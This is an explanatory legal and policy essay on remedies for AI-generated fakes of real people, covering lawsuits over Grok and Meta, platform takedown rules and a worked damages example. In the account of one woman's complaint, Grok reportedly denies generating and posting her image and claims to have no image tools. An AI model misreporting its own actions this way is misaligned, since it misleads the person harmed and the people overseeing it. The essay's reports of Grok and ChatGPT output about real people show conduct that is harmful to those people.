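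Both states rely on consumer protection law, alleging that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. This gets around Section 230 because a company's promises about its own product are its own words. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each willful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia also alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately bypassed the protections, and that X and Grok both prohibit explicit images of real people made without consent.

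People depicted in the images may get little from these suits. Virginia seeks restitution for consumers, but a woman whose photograph someone else uploaded may never have been a customer of X or Grok.

Minnesota went further and in May 2026 enacted a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures. xAI sued to block the ban days before it was due to take effect. A judge has refused more than once to suspend the law, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). One of the judge's reasons was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it didn't expect irreparable harm. That reason has little bearing on whether the ban will survive a full hearing.

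The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule, since the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks. She regards the European Commission's investigation of Grok as a test of whether regulators can enforce the Act. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

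### One complaint from report to court

On January 2, 2026, a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had used it to generate a new image of her and posted that image publicly. KQED reports that she asked X to take the new image down.

She alleges that X refused. According to her lawsuit, as described by Tech Policy Press, she then complained to Grok, which denied making the picture and claimed it had no image tools, yet apologized and called the situation "shitty". Grok's replies are poor evidence of what it did, but they show that she had nobody useful to talk to. She also alleges that the image had no AI label and stayed visible for three days, during which more than a hundred people saw it.

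She and three other women then sued. The company asked Judge Casey Pitts to pause the case while related criminal proceedings went ahead, and he refused in September. No court has decided whether her account is true.

If she had complained after May 19, X would have had 48 hours to act, provided the image showed nudity. That would have saved her about a day. A review before Grok posted anything would have helped far more. X's rules already banned such images when she complained, and X was applying them to a picture its own chatbot had published.

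### What the companies' own rules cover

The table summarizes the main rules on fakes of real people. The YouTube rules are those in force in late 2026. Most of the others date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have revised details since.

| Company | Who can complain | What breaks the rules | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The person imitated or her representative | A realistic AI version of an identifiable person | Remove or block the video, after considering parody and public interest |
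| Meta | Anyone, for most rules | Fakes used for scams, sexual images or impersonation | Remove those, and label other realistic AI content |
| TikTok | Anyone | A realistic fake of a private adult without permission, or of a public figure endorsing something | Remove the video |
| X | Anyone, for most rules | Sexual images without consent, or deceptive media likely to cause serious harm | Remove or label the post, or suspend the account |
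| Spotify | The artist or her representative | An unauthorized imitation of the artist's voice | Remove the song |
| Deezer | Nobody needs to, because software scans the songs | Nothing, since fully AI-generated songs are allowed | Label them and stop recommending them |
| OpenAI | Anyone who finds a misuse | A realistic likeness or voice used without consent in a misleading way | Refuse the request or suspend the user |
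| ElevenLabs (voice cloning) | Anyone who finds a misuse | Cloning a voice without permission | Block the clone or the user |

YouTube, Meta, TikTok and X let users contest at least some decisions. Meta's users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, but the board accepts very few cases. When Spotify announced its voice rule in September 2025, it did not describe an appeal process.

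A developer like OpenAI can stop a user from making more fakes, but it can't delete copies from other companies' sites, so its safeguards have to work before a fake is made. ElevenLabs, which sells cloned voices, requires customers who want its highest-quality clone to record themselves reading a text, and compares the recording with the voice samples. For its quick version, customers only have to confirm that they have the right to use the voice, which wouldn't have stopped the athletic director who faked his principal's voice. Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, tested six voice-cloning services in 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs and Lovo, had no meaningful technical check against cloning someone without consent.

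### How YouTube's system works

YouTube has the most elaborate system. A channel's owner or manager uploads a government identity document and a short video of her face, which YouTube turns into a mathematical template. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube then scans each new upload once for matches, but does not scan older videos. The owner reviews the matches and can request removal, file a copyright complaint or leave the video alone.

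Since August 2026 a complaint to YouTube can also become a "likeness claim", which may block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim by arguing that she had consent, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it isn't AI-generated, or that the person doesn't appear in it. The claim doesn't add a strike to her channel. An AI label doesn't give her permission to use someone's likeness, but YouTube considers labels when it reviews a privacy complaint.

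These two procedures differ in whether the uploader learns who complained, a difference the target might easily miss. YouTube promises not to give the uploader the name of anyone who files a privacy complaint. But Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that the uploader will see who filed a likeness claim and whose likeness YouTube detected. A woman whose former partner is harassing her may therefore prefer the privacy complaint.

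Automated scanning also misses a lot. *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an almost 12-minute AI-generated song in Eminem's voice spread widely on YouTube in September 2026. A system that looks for faces can't find a fake that only has a voice. YouTube announced that month that it was adding voice matching, but *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) lists it as a future feature. Until it works, singers have to find and report the songs themselves.

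### What the removal figures show

Companies publish little that would show whether these rules work. Spotify said in 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, but most spam doesn't imitate anyone. Sony says it has requested the removal of more than 135,000 fake songs, but that figure doesn't show how quickly the streaming services acted or how many songs came back under new titles.

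YouTube has said that creators flagged relatively few videos in the first year of likeness detection, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). That might mean harmful fakes are rare, or that early users were mostly celebrities who didn't mind fan videos. Some matches are also real clips of the person, which YouTube won't remove on privacy grounds. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the number of matches, requests and removals.

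In the best independent test, Li Qiwei and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X in 2024, then reported half as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the other 25 in more than three weeks.

The study was small, and the women in the pictures didn't exist, so X's reviewers may have had no real person to protect. But these limits don't easily explain the difference between 25 and zero. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives hosts a strong reason to act on copyright notices, and in 2024 no federal law did the same for intimate images. Repeating the experiment now would show whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act has changed that. The original result also suggests that a target who took the photograph used to make the image could send a copyright notice as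 well as any other complaint.

### Whom the rules serve badly

Famous people got most of these tools first. YouTube developed likeness detection with Creative Artists Agency, which represents film stars and athletes, and didn't open it to every adult with a channel until May 2026. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) describes a similar service for politicians and government officials, who must verify their identity through an outside company. TikTok had been testing one for creators since the summer.

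A shop assistant could now open a YouTube channel and enroll, but she would have to suspect that someone might fake her. Otherwise she depends on a friend to notice the video. YouTube also requires that other people be able to recognize her from the video, and warns that a first name or a fleeting image probably isn't enough. Her colleagues and most of her relatives can't complain for her. Limiting who can complain prevents meddling by strangers, but it also delays a complaint when she is asleep or afraid to look.

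Two cases the Oversight Board decided together in July 2024 illustrate the gap. Both concerned AI-generated nude images of women in public life, one American and one Indian. Meta removed the American woman's image automatically because it had added the picture to a database of banned images after seeing press reports. A user reported the Indian woman's image on Instagram, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without anyone looking at it, then closed the user's appeal the same way. Meta deleted the image only when the Board took up the case. The Board pointed out that many victims are private people whose cases never reach the news.

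Organizations have fewer options than individuals. YouTube doesn't accept privacy complaints filed for a company, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act protects only individuals. A business can report a fake that uses its trademark or copies its footage, and an employee whose face appears can file her own complaint. Neither helps much if a realistic video shows an invented fire at a factory with no logo or recognizable staff.

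When YouTube decides whether to remove a video, it gives weight to parody and satire, but it also considers whether the video shows a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate. A fake confession meant as a joke involves both considerations. YouTube has no duty to publish its reasons, so neither the person depicted nor the person who made the video can learn much from earlier cases. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says only that the company will evaluate the exceptions carefully.

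When a chatbot gives false answers in private, there is usually no post to remove. The developer can try to block the falsehood, but the block can be too broad. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower in the case. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write his name. This stopped it from repeating the false story, but also from giving the correct account or answering questions about other people named Brian Hood.

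## One case taken through every remedy

Suppose an advertisement for a fraudulent investment runs on a social network for nine days. It links to a page that copies the name and design of a national newspaper. In a video on the page, an AI-generated copy of a well-known news presenter recommends the investment. In a second video next to it, a dentist little known outside her town appears to say that the investment paid for her new clinic. The advertiser made the second video from a photograph on the clinic's website. The newspaper, the presenter and the dentist did not agree to any of this, and the advertiser makes a profit of $60,000.

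Assume for now that he lives in California, that the targets know who he is, and that he can pay. These conditions rarely all hold in real cases, but assuming them shows what targets could recover under each law if collecting the money weren't a problem.

### What each target could claim

The presenter has a good defamation claim. The video falsely shows her recommending a fraud, which could end a journalist's career. The advertiser knew it was false, so she can prove actual malice. She could recover money for lost work and distress, and possibly presumed damages. The dentist's claim is weaker because making a good investment isn't shameful. She would have to show that viewers took her for an accomplice in the fraud.

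The newspaper can also sue for defamation, but it would need evidence such as cancelled subscriptions. It is the only one of the three that could claim dilution, and it would have to show that its name is a household one. Even then it would probably get only an injunction, because a claimant who alleges tarnishment gets money only if the defendant meant to harm the mark's reputation, and this advertiser wanted readers to trust the newspaper. False designation of origin suits the newspaper better because it doesn't require fame, readers clearly could mistake the page for the newspaper's own, and a judge can award the advertiser's profits.

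The newspaper has no face or voice, so publicity and replica laws help only the presenter and the dentist.

### The sums

Section 3344 of California's Civil Code gives each woman the greater of $750 or her actual damages, plus any profits from the use of her identity that her damages don't already include. Suppose the presenter usually charges $40,000 for a commercial, and the dentist can't prove any loss. Suppose also that the judge attributes $30,000 of the profit to the presenter's identity, $5,000 to the dentist's, and the other $25,000 to the newspaper's name and the promise of high returns.

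- Presenter: $40,000 + $30,000 = $70,000
- Dentist: $750 + $5,000 = $5,750

The two awards total $75,750, which is $15,750 more than the advertiser made. The people he defrauded will also want their money back, so his profit wouldn't cover everyone's claims even if he still had all of it.

The presenter might not get the full $70,000. The advertiser will say that she lost no fee, because her employer would never have let her endorse an investment. Her best answer is that the fee measures what the use of her face was worth, and that Tom Waits won damages although he refuses all commercials. The advertiser will also say that the fee and the profits overlap, since anyone who had paid her $40,000 would have made $40,000 less in profit. A judge who accepted this second argument might award her only the $40,000.

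Proving that the misuse produced the profit is harder still. In Del Amo v. Baccash (court papers on Justia), a federal judge found that the claimant had proved neither a loss nor a link between the misuse and the defendants' profits, and awarded only the statutory minimum, $10,500 in all. If the presenter failed on both points, she would get $750. The best evidence might come from the advertiser's records. Online advertisers often test several versions of an advertisement, and the results for a version without the presenter would show how much she added.

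Both women could ask for punitive damages, which California allows only for "oppression, fraud, or malice", according to the Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law*. That shouldn't be hard to show here. They could add a common-law publicity claim to the statutory one but couldn't collect twice for the same injury.

The replica laws would produce similar awards. Tennessee's ELVIS Act sets no minimum, so the dentist would get only the $5,000 in profits. Under the NO FAKES bill, the presenter would also get $70,000, because her damages plus the advertiser's profits exceed the bill's fixed sum. If the advertiser is an individual, the fixed sum and the profits in the dentist's case are both $5,000, so she would get that amount, $750 less than under California law. If the advertiser traded through a company, the fixed sum would be $25,000.

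The bill covers the dentist only because the advertiser generated a new video of her. If he had put her real photograph beside invented praise, the ad would not contain a digital replica, though section 3344 would still apply.

| Remedy | Presenter | Newspaper | Dentist | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Good claim: lost work, distress, perhaps presumed damages | Possible claim: proven losses | Weak claim | Usually years |
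| Dilution | None | An injunction, if the name is famous | None | Weeks for a preliminary order, years for a final one |
| California section 3344 | $70,000 | None | $5,750 | Days or weeks for a first order, usually years for money |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | $70,000 | None | $5,000 | As in California |
| NO FAKES bill (not law) | $70,000 | None | $5,000, or $25,000 from a company | Probably days for removal, years for money |
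| Platform removal | Removal, no money | Removal, no money | Removal, no money | Hours to weeks, or never |

The newspaper may be able to get the page removed most quickly. If the page copies the newspaper's articles or photographs, the newspaper can send a copyright notice to the company that hosts the page. In the University of Michigan experiment, X acted only on the copyright notices. Removing the page would help all three targets, so the presenter and the dentist should probably contact the newspaper before contacting a lawyer.

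### When the advertiser can't be found

People who run this kind of scam are usually hard to locate. In two related lawsuits against Meta, investors blamed criminal networks operating out of China, which had allegedly advertised on Facebook and Instagram and then pressed people in WhatsApp groups to buy nearly worthless shares. A California judgment against someone in another country is of little use unless a court there will enforce it or the defendant has property in the United States. The remaining option is to sue the company that sold the scammer the advertisement.

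Two Florida financial advisers, John Suddeth and Sara Perkins, have sued Meta. They say that fraudsters used their likenesses to promote shares in Pheton Holdings, and that Meta profited from the advertisements. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists their claims, which include misappropriation, negligence, breach of contract and claims under trademark law.

Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed their first complaint in March 2026. The advisers had argued that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta, because the scammers alone had decided to use the advisers' likenesses and Meta's tools were content-neutral.

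The advisers then dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation had happened only inside encrypted WhatsApp groups. Meta called this concession "fatal" and asked Seeborg to end the case. Its request was still pending in August. Encrypted groups also pose a practical problem, because the presenter can't report a fake she can't see, and a host can't easily scan encrypted messages for it.

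On the day Seeborg dismissed the advisers' complaint, he let investors continue a similar case, Bouck v. Meta, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog. Unlike the advisers, these investors alleged that Meta's own AI had written part of the fraud. Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool generates additional text and images to accompany an advertiser's message. Seeborg held that the generated text was Meta's own creation, even though the scammers had inspired it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* compares the allegation with one in a 2024 ruling for Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose face had appeared in fake cryptocurrency advertisements.

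But in June Seeborg dismissed the Bouck investors' case under a 1998 law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying securities. The law covered their case because they had argued that Meta helped to write the false statements. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar suits in July.

That shouldn't stop the presenter, who bought no shares and would be suing on her own over the use of her face. But she would need to show what the host's AI contributed. If the advertiser uploaded a finished video and the host's tool only wrote "Trusted by millions" above it, the host could argue it had no part in cloning her.

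Forrest's case is the most encouraging for her. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts let him try to prove that Meta had been negligent in allowing the advertisements, as Stempel reported in *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest’s US lawsuit*. But the two sides were still arguing in April 2026, according to LatestLY's *Meta Faces Legal Challenge From Australian Businessman Andrew Forrest*, and few news presenters have Forrest's money to spend on lawyers.

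States can sue without any target paying for the case. Rhode Island has accused Meta of profiting from scam advertisements on its services and helping to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). If Rhode Island wins, Meta might have to screen advertisers better, which would protect future targets, but it wouldn't necessarily owe anything to the people whose faces the scammers used.

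### Copies, cost and delay

Suppose the advertisement disappears after nine days, but 300 people have saved the video and reposted it, some because they believe it and some to laugh at it. Most aren't selling anything, so section 3344 doesn't apply to them. A defamation claim probably wouldn't help either, because the California Supreme Court held in Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006) that Section 230 protects individual users who repost what somebody else wrote. The presenter would have to ask the hosts to remove each copy, unless they match copies automatically.

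California also generally allows a person only one claim for damages over a single publication, however many people see it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Miller v. Collectors Universe, Inc* (2007), this rule didn't apply in the case about the certificates of authenticity. But the claimant still got only $750, so the dentist shouldn't expect more money just because many people saw the video.

The dentist's claim is hardly worth bringing on its own. At $400 an hour, $5,750 pays for about 14 hours of a lawyer's time, which might not cover the complaint and the first motion. Section 3344 makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so she could also end up owing the other side's. If she sued the host and had a 10% chance of owing $50,000 in fees, that risk would cost her $5,000 on average. The NO FAKES bill would spare her that risk unless she sued in bad faith.

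Even a fast court would probably be too slow. Suppose the advertisement appears on a Monday and a colleague shows it to the presenter on Thursday. Her lawyer files for a temporary restraining order the following Monday, and a judge signs it on Tuesday, the ninth day. The advertiser receives it the same day and has two business days, until Thursday, to comply, but he has already taken the advertisement down and kept the money.

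An order could still matter if he planned to run the advertisement again. But of the remedies in the table, only a prompt response from the host reliably stops an advertisement like this one while it is running.

### Fixed and presumed damages

The most popular reform is to raise the amount a target can claim without proving a loss. The NO FAKES bill takes this approach, and S&P Global lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the record companies' association, Disney and Getty Images among its supporters. The trade group NetChoice opposed the bill and, like other critics, worried that hosts would remove lawful content.

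Fixed sums can also produce absurd results when a statute multiplies them. In 2009 a Minnesota jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs, or $80,000 a song, under copyright law's rules on willful infringement. An appeals court later set the award at $222,000, still far more than the songs would have cost. The bill's fixed sum for individuals is modest by comparison, but hosts that don't try to comply are charged for each copy or display, and those charges could multiply in the same way, up to the bill's limit.

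Higher minimum damages would help the dentist only if she could collect them from someone. A rule making the defendant pay her lawyer if she wins would probably help more, since it would let a lawyer take the case without charging her in advance.

Presumed damages in defamation would make less difference. The Supreme Court restricted them in Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), partly because juries could use them to punish unpopular opinions. That restriction already doesn't protect a deliberate fraudster, because he knew his statements were false. The beneficiaries would be people whom a chatbot defames by accident, but for speech on public matters, Congress can't give them presumed damages without a change in constitutional law.

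### Small tribunals

A tribunal that decided simple cases in a few weeks without lawyers would suit the dentist. The United States has had one for copyright since 2022, the Copyright Claims Board, which charges $100 for a claim and can award up to $30,000. Her $5,750 would be well under that limit.

Photographers and other independent creators had wanted such a tribunal because they couldn't afford federal court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it, arguing that ordinary people would overlook or misunderstand a notice and then owe thousands of dollars by default. Congress responded to this worry by letting anyone opt out, which also lets a well-advised defendant avoid the Board. The Board also can't hear claims against people living abroad. A similar board for digital replicas would therefore miss many scammers.

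British Columbia's tribunal for intimate images is a better model in one respect, because it can give orders to platforms. Since 2024 it has handled real and altered images through a largely online process. In 2025 it ordered X to pay 100,000 Canadian dollars for failing to take down an image properly, after X blocked it only within Canada and argued that this was enough.

An American version would have trouble with the constitutional right to a jury, which applies mainly to claims for money. A tribunal that could only order removal would face fewer obstacles from that right, but a judge would still need to be able to review its decisions because some of the videos would be satire. The dentist would get no money, but the tribunal could act even when nobody knows who made the fake.

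### Corrections and traceable content

Campaigners such as Avaaz have proposed that platforms send corrections to everyone who saw a false post. This is more practical for an advertisement than for a newspaper story, because the platform already records which accounts it showed the advertisement to, at least for billing.

The main American objection is constitutional. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized. A law requiring X to send out the target's account of a political dispute might also be struck down. A short notice that a paid advertisement was fraudulent should be easier to defend, since the government has more power to regulate commercial speech.

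Judging by the experiments on Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, a correction might do little for the presenter's reputation, but it could warn investors in time to stop a bank transfer. It would also give the dentist something to show her patients.

Some companies would rather make fakes easier to trace. Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC helped to create C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a signed record to a file of where it came from and how it was edited. California passed a law in 2024 that requires large AI developers to embed a hidden mark in generated pictures, video and audio, with the developer's name and the time of creation. The mark doesn't name the user, but the presenter can use it to find out which developer to ask, and the developer may be able to match the time to an account.

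Scammers can choose software that adds no marks, and copying a file often removes its attached record. The human rights group Witness has also worried that tracing systems could expose people who film abuses by their own governments.

For advertisements, the host could use a simpler method and check who is paying before it runs them. Taiwan passed a law in 2024 that requires large advertising platforms to do this. Criminals can use stolen identities, and the checks add some cost for honest small businesses, but checks would make it harder for one scammer to open dozens of accounts. Checking advertisers would probably have protected the presenter better than any right to sue afterwards.

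### Developers who ignore notices

Eugene Volokh has proposed holding developers liable for falsehoods that their systems keep producing after a complaint. His proposal could also cover cloned faces and voices. The presenter would tell the developer that one of its users was cloning her, and the developer would have to close that user's account or block the clone.

The U.S. Senate text of the NO FAKES bill does not go this far. It protects the makers of general-purpose tools even if they know what a user is publishing. The developer would owe the presenter nothing under the bill, even if it had ignored repeated letters from her.

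Developers have a fair argument for some protection from liability. A developer that owed damages after every complaint would block first and investigate later, much as critics expect hosts to do. OpenAI's filter on the name Brian Hood shows how crude such a block can be. A developer that offers its model for download can't block anything when the model runs on someone else's computer.

Notice does make it easier to decide whether a company knew about a fake. In Bouck, Meta said that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee had seen them. Seeborg called this response "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. The post on Eric Goldman's blog criticized his brief treatment of the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. If the presenter's letter reaches an employee who can act on it, a court needn't answer that question.

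A reasonable version of the rule would require the presenter to identify a particular clone or account and give the developer a few days to respond. It would cover only systems the developer runs itself, and would protect a developer that had good reason to think the use was parody or that the presenter had consented. This wouldn't undo the harm done in the first nine days, but it could stop the advertiser from using the same voice next month.
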